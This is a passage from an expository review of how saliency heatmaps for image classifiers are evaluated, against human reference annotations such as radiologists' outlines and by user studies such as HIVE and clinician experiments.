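Map A scores better on deletion because the classifier relies on the snow. But most people would consider snow a bad reason to call a dog a husky, and no test that only runs the model can detect this. Someone deciding whether to trust the classifier also needs a record of what a good reason would look like. Researchers get one by asking people to mark the part of each image that supports the label. They then measure how closely the heatmap matches the marks.

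With a reference map such as a radiologist's outline, anyone can see what the heatmap had to match. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* that one set of annotations can serve for many attribution methods, whereas new methods may need new ratings from people. Comparing heatmaps with annotations also bears on whether the model uses evidence that a person would accept. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason for using heatmaps in medicine, where a network may concentrate on the same region as an expert or on something irrelevant that tends to accompany the disease. Researchers disagree about whether a heatmap ought to match human expectations at all, but annotations make the match measurable.

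### How people make reference maps

The simplest reference is a bounding box, a rectangle around the object. A box around the husky would have snow in its corners, so a heatmap could get credit for highlighting some of the snow. An outline of the dog, also called a segmentation mask, avoids this but takes longer to draw. Both treat everything inside as equally important, even if the ears matter more than the fur.

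Mohseni and colleagues asked people to use a mouse to draw a loop around the areas of an image that explain the object, and combined the loops of ten people per image. They also describe two earlier projects that borrowed from games. In one, participants suggested regions of interest and then guessed which regions previous participants had suggested. In the other, participants sharpened parts of a blurred image to answer a question about it. Sharpening records what a person needed to see, which may differ from what they would circle afterwards.

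Eye tracking records where people's gaze rests on an image, and smoothing these points gives a map of where they looked longest. This method doesn't require people to know which areas they used. But people look at things for many reasons. A radiologist may study a shadow for several seconds before deciding that it is harmless, and the map would show the shadow as important.

### Scores for overlap

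Let $H(u) \ge 0$ be the heatmap's value at pixel $u$, and let $M$ be the set of pixels that people marked. The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel. If it lies in $M$, the heatmap scores a hit, and a method's hit rate is the share of its heatmaps that do so. The energy version uses the whole heatmap and measures how much of the total importance falls inside the marked region:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{u \in M} H(u)}{\sum_{u} H(u)}.$$

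The precision score that Fresz and colleagues computed on mosaics is the same calculation, with whole photographs in place of marked regions.

Other scores need a yes or no for each pixel, so the evaluator chooses a threshold and keeps the set $S$ of pixels whose values exceed it. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that $S$ and $M$ share by the area that they cover together. Boggust and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, add two scores that separate the ways in which a heatmap can miss:

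$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|S \cup M|}, \qquad \text{ground-truth coverage} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|S|}.$$

Ground-truth coverage is low when the heatmap leaves out much of the marked region, and saliency coverage is low when much of the heatmap lies outside that region.

For the husky photograph, suppose an annotator outlined the dog and the snow, ears and fur are equal in area. Map A gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let map B give the ears 0.75, the fur 0.25 and the snow nothing. With a threshold of 0.2, the scores are:

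| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| Energy | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| IoU | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Ground-truth coverage | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Saliency coverage | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Map B does better than map A on every score that uses the outline, which reverses the result from deletion. How much better depends on the threshold. At 0.5, map A keeps only the snow and its IoU falls to 0, while map B keeps only the ears and its IoU falls to 0.5.

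Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much the threshold matters on real X-rays, using class activation mapping (an older technique that Grad-CAM generalises) among other methods. With the threshold halfway up each heatmap's range, the boxes around the highlighted areas had a median area 5.92 times that of the radiologists' boxes. A box with $\rho$ times the area of the reference box cannot have an IoU above $1/\rho$, even if it contains the whole reference, so a box 5.92 times as large cannot score above 0.17. Raising the threshold to three quarters of the range reduced the ratio to 1.45. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 then rose from 52.7% to 58.6%, but the share that reached 0.5 fell from 14.1% to 5.9%. The same heatmaps can therefore score better or worse depending on the threshold and on how much overlap the evaluator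 requires.

The energy score needs no threshold, but it depends on the size of the marked region. If a dog fills 70% of a photograph, a uniform heatmap scores 0.7. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the energy score by the region's share of the image, so a uniform heatmap always scores 1.

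None of these scores shows which part of the dog a heatmap covers. In an example from *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* by Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), RISE and Grad-CAM score 86.9 and 86.6 in the pointing game, which gives almost no idea of how their heatmaps differ. Tursun and colleagues propose a separate score for each part of an object, such as its head or legs. Someone has to outline every part, but they argue that a fairly small test set is enough.

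### Ten annotators instead of one outline

Mohseni and colleagues tested whether it is worth asking ten people to annotate each photograph. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, annotated 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. Overlaying the ten annotations of a photograph gives a graded mask, with the highest values where most people agreed. Annotators tended to mark the faces of living things.

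The graded mask can be compared with a heatmap directly, without a threshold. Mohseni and colleagues scaled both to run from 0 to 1 and took the mean absolute error over all $N$ pixels:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} |H(u) - M(u)|,$$

where $M(u)$ is now the mask's value at pixel $u$. If all ten people circled the husky's ears and five of them included the fur, the mask would have the values 1 and 0.5, with 0 for the snow. Map B, rescaled so that the ears have the value 1, gives the fur 0.33. Its error is 0.06 against the graded mask and 0.22 against a plain outline, because the outline demands that the fur be as bright as the ears.

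They then took 100 photographs of cats and dogs, made Grad-CAM heatmaps for a VGG-19 network, and had 200 workers rate the heatmaps from 1 to 10 for how well they explained the object. Heatmap scores against the graded masks had a correlation of 0.428 with these ratings, compared with 0.268 for scores against plain outlines. The graded masks are therefore a better guide to what people consider a good heatmap, but scores against them still account for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

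Some of the mismatch may come from the raters. None of them gave any heatmap less than 3, even for photographs of several animals where the heatmap highlighted only one and matched both kinds of reference badly. In general, raters objected more to a heatmap that missed part of the animal than to one that spread into the background, whereas mean absolute error weights the two mistakes equally. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) found a similar preference for heatmaps that cover too much over those that cover too little, though how the heatmaps were displayed also affected people's judgements.

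The benchmark could not reveal that people accept background as evidence, because Mohseni and colleagues cut every mask down to the exact outline of the object to remove slips of the mouse. Even if all ten annotators had circled the snow, the finished mask would have excluded it. The benchmark is also not meant to test faithfulness, which Mohseni and colleagues assume the heatmaps already have.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

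A radiologist's outline has more authority than a crowd worker's, and chest X-rays are now the main images used for this kind of evaluation. Saporta and colleagues' CheXlocalize benchmark has outlines of ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and support devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for the test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. A separate group of three drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding, which gave a human score to compare the heatmaps with.

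The seven methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and Occlusion. Saporta and colleagues generally got the best results from Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network, so they compared this combination with the radiologists. They counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that its missed diagnoses would not lower the heatmaps' scores.

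In the July 2022 version of their paper, Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' for five findings and higher for two. Its hit rate was lower for seven and higher for none. The average shortfall was 26.6% on IoU and 29.4% on hit rate. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places at once. Lung lesions had the largest gap, with Grad-CAM's IoU 76.2% below the radiologists'.

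Later work confirmed the gap with newly trained networks. Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on 520 of the CheXlocalize findings and got a hit rate of 57.5% for a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a network that processes the image as a grid of patches. The radiologists' points scored 88.8%. The hit rate also varied widely between types of finding. The DenseNet's heatmaps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the American hospital that supplied its training data, but only 5.3% of thickened lung linings in X-rays from Hanoi.

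The high figure for hearts may have little to do with the heatmaps, because the heart is in roughly the same place on every X-ray. To test how much of a localisation score could come from position alone, Qiu kept the size of the box that a heatmap produced but shifted it, placed it at random or put it in the centre of the image. Qiu then compared the original box with the best-scoring of these three. On another collection, ChestX-ray14, a moved box scored 100% for enlarged hearts under a lenient criterion, so Qiu excluded that finding. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat their moved boxes on only two to four of the remaining seven findings.

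The results on CheXlocalize were no better. A Grad-CAM box passed the test if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the radiologists' box. Averaged over the findings, 59.8% of the boxes passed, compared with 60.6% of the moved ones. In the same test, the radiologists' boxes did better than their moved versions on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested, so the task was possible. The heatmaps' scores in the original study may therefore partly reflect where diseases usually are.

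CheXlocalize remains in use. *MedicalPatchNet* uses it to compare the heatmaps of a new network design with those of Grad-CAM and two related methods, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses it to test whether language models that accept images can locate a disease.

### Artworks

Some things people look for in pictures, such as tumours, have a location, but many have no agreed boundary. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) studied heatmaps for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. A heatmap for the prompt "snake" is supposed to show which parts of a painting raised the score for that word.

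Schneider recruited 33 participants, mostly with basic training in art history, and showed them seven artworks with two prompts for each. Participants marked the relevant regions with a mouse, then ranked heatmaps from seven methods by how well they matched the marks. CLIP Surgery, which was designed for CLIP, the model being explained, ranked near the top with LeGrad and ScoreCAM. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked near the bottom.

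A larger test without participants gave a similar ranking of the methods. Schneider turned heatmaps for nearly 2,000 artworks into boxes, using the best threshold for each method, and compared them with annotated boxes. On the ArtDL collection, 52.3% of CLIP Surgery's boxes reached an IoU of 0.3, compared with 43.8% for LeGrad and 26.8% for Grad-CAM. On IconArt, the figures were 28.8%, 27.2% and 13.9%. IconArt has many more small objects, and CLIP Surgery reached an IoU of 0.3 for 66.2% of the large objects in that collection but only 8.6% of the small ones.

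The two tests support each other less strongly than they seem to. Participants were told to judge the heatmaps against the marks they had just made, so both tests measure overlap with those marks. LeGrad also ran on a different version of CLIP from the other six methods, which may partly explain its results.

### How far annotators agree

A score against a reference means little if another annotator would have drawn a very different one. Schneider measured agreement on the rankings with Kendall's W. If $m$ people rank $n$ heatmaps, and $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that heatmap $i$ receives,

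$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of these sums. W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if the sums are all equal. It was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for the snake in *Adam and Eve*, but low for "lustful" and for the Sphinx in a painting by Ingres. People therefore agreed fairly well on concrete things with clear edges, and much less on an abstract quality. These figures describe agreement about the heatmaps, and the marks themselves may have varied more or less than that.

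Participants can also agree on marks that are wrong. Botticelli's *Lamentation* shows the Virgin Mary with two other women, and participants often marked the others as the Virgin too. In the Ingres painting, they mostly marked only the most prominent of three left feet. A heatmap that highlighted all three would have scored worse against these marks than one that highlighted only the most prominent.

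Radiologists agree well about where a finding is, as their hit rate of 88.8% suggests, but less about how far it extends. Qiu compared 1,294 pairs of outlines from the two groups of radiologists in CheXlocalize. Both groups had the same instructions, yet the second group's outlines had a median area 68% of the first group's and were larger in 14.7% of cases. An outline with 68% of the reference's area has an IoU of at most 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference. This might partly explain why Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on IoU for two findings, since a broad heatmap region can match a large outline better than a smaller outline does.

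The choice of reference group also affects the result. In one version of Qiu's test, the radiologists' boxes scored better than moved copies of the same boxes on seven of eight findings when the larger outlines were the reference, but on only four when the smaller ones were. Nobody can check agreement this way on ChestX-ray14, because a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding.

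### A bad heatmap or a bad model

A low score can come from a poor heatmap or from a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. This is the main objection to all these scores, and it also applied to those of Fresz and colleagues. Map A has an energy score of 0.4 because the classifier relies on the snow, but an evaluator who saw only the score could not know that.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which cause explained their poor results. For example, the network detected support devices almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. This hit rate may be low because the network recognised these patients by something other than the device, or because Grad-CAM's coarse grid cannot pick out a thin tube.

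High scores are also ambiguous, because a heatmap can do about as well as the standard methods without explaining the classifier at all. Qiu built a heatmap that uses nothing from the classifier. It compares each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays, using a separate network trained without disease labels, and highlights whatever is unusual. Averaged over the findings, 50.4% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, compared with 48.4% for class activation mapping and 53.3% for Grad-CAM. When Qiu multiplied this heatmap by one from the classifier, more boxes reached that IoU. But when Qiu hid patches of the image to see which ones affected the classifier, the combined heatmap matched the results worst of the three.

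Boggust and colleagues put overlap to a different use. They take the heatmap as a description of the model and use its overlap with the human reference to find out what the model is doing. Combining the three coverage scores with whether the prediction was right gives eight patterns:

| Heatmap and reference | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They mostly coincide | Human aligned | Confuser |
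| The heatmap covers only part of the reference | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The heatmap covers the reference and much else | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| They hardly overlap | Sufficient context | Distractor |

With a threshold of 0.5, map A falls under "sufficient context" because the classifier identified the husky correctly from the snow alone. A developer could sort thousands of photographs this way and check that group first. A low score is then a finding about the model, so the objection no longer applies.

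This diagnosis only works if the heatmap is faithful. Using Map B, which keeps only the ears, the developer would put the same photograph under "sufficient subset" and conclude that the classifier recognises huskies by their ears, whether or not it does. The developer therefore cannot use overlap to choose the attribution method and must check faithfulness separately.

Using several heatmap methods can help a little in judging whether a poor heatmap reflects the model or the method. Schneider's heatmaps for the two thieves in a crucifixion scene were incoherent. Two methods weakly highlighted both men, and another highlighted only the feet of one. Schneider concludes that CLIP has no stable visual concept of "thief". This is more plausible than if only one method had failed on the prompt, although methods that share a weakness could fail together.

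Catching individual mistakes with overlap is harder. Chapagai and colleagues tried this on 303,768 decisions by each of their two networks, at the training hospital and at hospitals elsewhere. A hospital using such a system has no outlines of the disease in new X-rays, so they measured how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest as a whole. Although both networks had passed a randomisation test, their heatmaps for false alarms were usually as concentrated on the chest as those for correct detections. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for the disease, which also lies in the chest.

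When Chapagai and colleagues calibrated an error detector at the training hospital, adding the overlap score to the model's own confidence raised the area under the ROC curve by at most 0.011. Recalibrating with labelled cases from each hospital raised it by up to 0.052 for missed findings but did not help detect false alarms. At the training hospital, 63.6% of the DenseNet's detections were false alarms, and keeping only the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest raised that share to 64.8%. A finer reference than the chest might do better, since a heatmap on the wrong lung would still score well.

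## Judging a heatmap by what people can do with it

A heatmap that perfectly matches a radiologist's outline of a tumour may not help the radiologist, who could already see the tumour. A good deletion score doesn't guarantee that a heatmap will help either, because viewers may not be able to tell from it what the classifier relied on. If people want explanations to help them do a task, the direct test is to measure how well they do it with and without heatmaps.

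In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) argue that visual explanations in general should be judged by what people can do with them. They object that deletion and overlap scores are disconnected from how people use explanations, such as to notice a model's errors or decide how far to trust it.

### Why ratings are not enough

People can be satisfied with an explanation they haven't understood, so asking viewers whether the heatmaps helped is easier than testing them but can mislead. Kim and colleagues had participants rate their understanding of an explanation method three times, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after an introduction to the method and 3.8 after a task that used it, then dropped to 3.5 once participants saw their task scores. Several said they had done worse than expected, and nobody said they had done better than expected.

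The same participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over a model with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving.

Other studies have found a similar gap between ratings and performance. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency heatmaps and notes that heatmaps often increase the trust people report without improving the decisions they make with the model. Which of two explanation methods is better can also depend on whether researchers measure ratings or performance.

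Low ratings are inconclusive too. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, a 2025 paper on a muscle disease, seven radiologists judged five heatmaps, and none agreed that the heatmaps were specific. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons tried several kinds of explanation and gave heatmaps the lowest average satisfaction score. One complained that he or she could tell where the system was looking but not how confident it was. Such comments are useful to a designer, but a surgeon who dislikes a heatmap might still make fewer mistakes with it.

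### Tasks about the model and tasks about the image

Performance depends on the task, and Müller sorts the tasks into two groups. In 54.4% of the studies, people had to work out something about the model, for instance by predicting its output or spotting a bias. In 39.7%, they had to make a decision about the image, such as naming the species of a bird or diagnosing a disease. The other 5.9% included both.

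Which of the two husky maps is better depends on the task, even when the photograph, the classifier and both heatmaps stay the same. Suppose a tester has to predict whether the classifier will also call a malamute in the snow a husky. Map A, with its bright snow, suggests that it will, whereas map B suggests that the answer depends on the ears. Map A is therefore better for this task. Map B is still better for someone learning to recognise the breed.

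The boundary between the groups is not always clear. Müller classed a task as about the image if participants decided whether a fragment of a picture matched a word, but put it in the other group if they accepted or rejected a model's label for a picture. Müller admits that the two tasks have the same structure.

### HIVE

Kim and colleagues designed HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) as a common test for very different kinds of explanation. It covers two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a network that adds up the evidence from small regions of an image, so its heatmap is part of how it reaches a decision. Prototypes are small patches of training photographs that a network treats as typical.

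HIVE has two main tasks. In the agreement task, a participant sees one prediction with its explanation and judges whether the prediction is right. In the distinction task, the participant sees explanations for four possible classes and picks the correct class. For the heatmap methods, participants also did a simulation task, in which they picked the class they thought the network had chosen.

People might answer such questions from what they know about the objects instead of from the explanations. Kim and colleagues therefore used photographs of 200 bird species, which are hard for anyone but a birdwatcher, and hid the names of the classes. They also ran some of the tests on ImageNet. In total they carried out 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through Mechanical Turk. The results for the birds were:

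| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class picked when the network was right | Right class picked when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants believed most of the predictions they saw, including the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM, they believed correct predictions only about five percentage points more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one has just been told. The distinction task was meant to reduce this bias by making people compare several explanations. Grad-CAM did well on it when the network was right, but when the network was wrong, participants found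 the correct class 26.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The simulation task helps explain this collapse. When the network was wrong, participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps still identified the class it had chosen 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps gave them some information about the network's choice but almost none about the right answer. That is reasonable for an explanation of the network, but it makes the heatmaps of little use for correcting the network's mistakes.

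HIVE has no condition without explanations. It hid the class names, so participants without explanations would have had nothing to base an answer on. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the scores with chance, which Müller describes as perhaps the weakest baseline of all. But people who use a classifier normally see the name of the predicted class, and HIVE doesn't show whether a heatmap helps them once they know the name.

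Fitting four methods into one test also meant changing some of them. ProtoTree's bird model had 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE presents prototypes differently from how the models use them, and that people's ratings of vague qualities on fine scales are unreliable. These objections mostly concern prototypes, but any common test faces a related difficulty. Some explanations will be too complicated for participants in their original form, and researchers who simplify them are no longer testing quite the same explanations.

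Vikram Ramaswamy, one of HIVE's authors, and colleagues also used HIVE to design studies of explanations based on examples and concepts. Kim and colleagues considered their setup far from real use and never claimed that it settled how useful heatmaps are in practice. They wanted future studies to include experts in the application area.

### Guessing the prompt from a heatmap

A more recent simulation task concerns heatmaps for text prompts in models such as CLIP. A heatmap for the prompt "cat" may highlight a dog, even if there is no cat in the photograph. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the way such models represent text. Each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and related prompts have similar embeddings. If the heatmap depends linearly on the embedding, which is roughly true of many methods, then

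$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos(\theta)\, V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{cat}}$ and $V_{\text{dog}}$ are the heatmaps for the two prompts, $\theta$ is the angle between their embeddings, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of the "cat" embedding that shares nothing with "dog". The heatmap for the absent cat therefore contains a weaker copy of the heatmap for the dog. The average cosine between the embeddings of two ImageNet class names is 0.59, so the copy may not be faint. Bilgiç and colleagues propose a correction called Orthogonal Semantic Projection, which removes whatever the prompt's embedding shares with a list of competing concepts.

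They tested the correction on 200 people, using 50 photographs that each contained at least two kinds of object. For each photograph, they made heatmaps for three prompts with five attribution methods, with and without the correction, which gave 1,500 heatmaps in total. Each participant saw 30 of these, plus an easy one as an attention check, which 98% passed. Without knowing the prompt, participants had to say which of two classes of object in the photograph the model was focusing on, or answer "neither". They also rated their confidence and, after learning the answer, how well the heatmap had worked.

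The correction improved accuracy and both ratings. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation inside them, gave $F(1,1950)=149.8$ for the effect of the correction on accuracy and $F(4,1950)=87.1$ for the effect of the attribution method. These values can be converted into a measure of size,

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F\,d_1}{F\,d_1+d_2},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two numbers in brackets. The result is 0.07 for the correction and 0.15 for the method. The correction therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy that the other factors leave unexplained. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for an effect of this size in so many answers, but the choice of attribution method mattered more.

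The user study's design favoured the correction because the list of competing concepts contained only two objects from the photograph and one that was absent. The correction could therefore remove the overlap with the alternatives that participants had to tell apart. Someone using the method on new photographs would need to know which alternatives to list, although Bilgiç and colleagues did improve overlap scores with much longer, general lists.

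The task also favours heatmaps that highlight an object. Suppose participants saw map A and had to choose between "dog", "tree" and "neither". Most would presumably see the bright snow and answer "neither", which the experimenter would count as a failure of the heatmap, while map B would get full marks. Guessing the prompt is a good test of whether people can tell heatmaps for different prompts apart, but it can penalise a heatmap for showing that the model relied on the background.

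### Müller's 68 studies

HIVE and the prompt-guessing study each used one kind of task, so neither could show how much its result depended on that task. Müller's review covers many more tasks, drawn from 68 user studies in 52 publications from 2016 to 2024. All of the studies used real attribution methods on real networks and measured participants' performance, and Müller excluded studies that only collected ratings. Grad-CAM was by far the most common method, appearing in 57.4% of the studies.

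Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with a baseline that had no explanations. Of these, 55.3% reported benefits, 29.8% reported harms and 70.2% reported null effects. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study counts once for each kind of outcome it reports. For example, a study would count in all three groups if it found that heatmaps made people more accurate when the classifier was wrong, less accurate when it was right, and no faster in either case.

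The percentages correspond to 26 studies with benefits, 14 with harms and 33 with null effects. Since there are only 47 studies, at least 12 must have found both a benefit and a null effect, so 55.3% is not the chance that a heatmap helps. Müller also warns that the figures ignore how large or consistent an effect was, so a clear overall benefit counts the same as a harm in a single condition. The figures are still enough to reject the claims that heatmaps generally improve performance or that they never do.

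### What the results depended on

Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or a bug. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, LIME helped students notice that a classifier relied on snow. In other studies, people with heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a normal one. But participants did not fully reject the biased models, and developers who found one apparent problem in a few heatmaps sometimes stopped looking for others.

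Whether heatmaps help people predict a network's output can depend on what they need to understand about the network. Müller's best illustration is a set of three prediction experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022). Heatmaps helped when the underlying problem was a bias, and when participants had to learn how the network told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They did not help when participants had to understand why the network kept misclassifying certain images by confusing two similar classes. Calling all three experiments "simulation tasks" hides these differences in what participants had to understand.

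Müller's explanation is that a heatmap shows which part of the image the network used, but not how the network used it. If the network mistakes one species of fox for another because their muzzles look alike, the heatmap may highlight the muzzle for both species, and the viewer learns nothing about the mistake. But if the network relies on the snow instead of the animal, the highlighted location is enough to reveal the problem.

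The results for tasks about the image were much worse. Heatmaps did little to help people classify everyday objects or distinguish similar birds or dogs. They did not help people estimate age from faces, probably because people know where to look for wrinkles but not how to judge age from them. They usually did not help experts classify medical images or sonar images of mines. Chess players chose better moves with one kind of heatmap and worse moves with two others.

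Teaching was the exception. Learners who saw heatmaps as feedback while practising telling similar classes apart did better on a later test. This fits the same explanation, since a beginner often doesn't know which part of a bird to look at, but may easily see the difference once someone points to it.

In tasks about the model, heatmaps mostly helped when the prediction was wrong, because a strange highlight can expose an error. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the prediction was right, because people tend to follow the highlight. Müller cites a study by Sayres and colleagues (2019) in which heatmaps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. In a study by Cau and colleagues (2023), heatmaps made people agree more often with the model's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

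The third influence was what the heatmaps were compared with. Heatmaps tended to beat random guessing, though none of these studies found that they did so in every condition. But of the 25 studies that compared ordinary heatmaps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, 76.0% found the ordinary heatmaps inferior. Müller points out that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method, so this figure calls for some caution. People with heatmaps also usually did no better than the model working alone. In the few studies where they did, people without heatmaps, or with deliberately uninformative ones, improved in much the same way.

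### Clinicians who read images with heatmaps

Medicine is where people most often argue that heatmaps are needed. In radiography, the hope is that a heatmap will let a reader see whether the model used the appropriate part of the image, according to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They found that heatmaps and similar explanations were often linked to better opinions of the system, but their link to clinicians' decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

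*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly careful experiment on diagnosing genetic syndromes that affect the face. Thirty-one medical geneticists were randomly assigned to two groups. Everyone first diagnosed 18 photographs unaided, choosing from five syndromes or "unaffected", and then saw each photograph again with a network's predictions. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw heatmaps and scores for the importance of regions such as the eyes and mouth. The other 18 geneticists saw only the predictions, so the difference between the groups should reflect the effect of the explanations rather than the predictions.

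Sümer and colleagues scored each changed diagnosis as +1 if it became right and −1 if it became wrong, then averaged the scores over all the photographs. The average was 0.056 with predictions alone and 0.031 with predictions and explanations, or about one extra correct diagnosis per 18 photographs compared with one per 32. The groups were small and the results varied widely, so this is not evidence that the explanations did harm, but it does count against a large benefit.

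The size of the change depended heavily on whether the network was right:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the network was right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Change in accuracy when the network was wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
| Change in confidence when the network was right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Change in confidence when the network was wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

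The explanations seem to have made the geneticists more doubtful when the network was wrong, but these geneticists abandoned correct diagnoses about as often as the group without explanations.

Sümer and colleagues deliberately chose photographs so that the network was wrong about a third of them. This choice affects the overall result. If $p$ is the share of photographs on which the network is right, and $g$ and $h$ are the changes in accuracy when it is right and wrong, then

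$$\text{average change} = p\,g + (1-p)\,h.$$

With $p = 2/3$, the group that saw only predictions gains the reported 0.056. The same reactions would give a gain of 0.15 with $p = 0.9$ and a loss of 0.01 with $p = 0.5$. These projections are rough, since clinicians would probably react differently to a network that was wrong half the time. Still, two studies of the same heatmaps could reach opposite conclusions because one included more of the network's mistakes.

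*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which would cut the errors from about 30 images to one, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every scan when the heatmaps appeared, so some of the gain may come from the second look. Some may also come from the network's finding, because a heatmap shows where the network suspects a tumour. The study had no condition that gave radiologists the finding without the heatmap, so it can't show whether the explanation added anything. Müller excluded several medical studies for mixing up the effects of the finding and the explanation.

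The same problem affects larger studies. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a test in which 33 ophthalmologists first made diagnoses from retinal photographs alone. They were then shown the five most likely diseases, the five most likely abnormalities and a heatmap together. Such a test can show whether the combined information helps, which may be what a hospital wants to know, but it cannot show how much the heatmap contributed.

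Clinicians may also reject good advice because of a heatmap. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) reports a case in which a network correctly classified a lesion as malignant after eight readers had called it benign. Seven thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and only one, a senior reader, switched to malignant. This is a single case, chosen because it was controversial, and the readers might have ignored the prediction even without the heatmap.

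### Why these studies have not produced a standard

The scores in these studies are not directly comparable. Participants in HIVE picked one of four unnamed birds, participants in the prompt-guessing study chose between two objects and "neither", and geneticists made diagnoses. The first two studies had no useful condition without heatmaps, while the geneticists' study had two, one with no help and one with predictions only. An attribution method that raised accuracy by ten points in one of these studies might have no effect on it in the others.

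Participants differ just as much. At least 61.8% of the studies Müller reviewed used laypeople, and another 16.2% gave no information about who took part. Only six studies (8.8%) used experts in the subject of the images. Results from crowd workers who sort photographs of everyday objects may be a poor guide to how radiologists would perform. The reporting is also weak, since only 52.9% of the studies included statistical analyses of how people performed. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, so as to cover as many conditions as possible, and thinks most of the studies are open to concerns about method.

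A more basic problem is that performance on many of the tasks hardly depends on the quality of the heatmap. When Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate ages from faces, distorted heatmaps led to the same accuracy as normal ones. A task like this can't be used to choose between attribution methods, however many people take part. Better heatmaps can even do harm, as in a study by Maehigashi and colleagues (2023), where well-placed highlights led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right.

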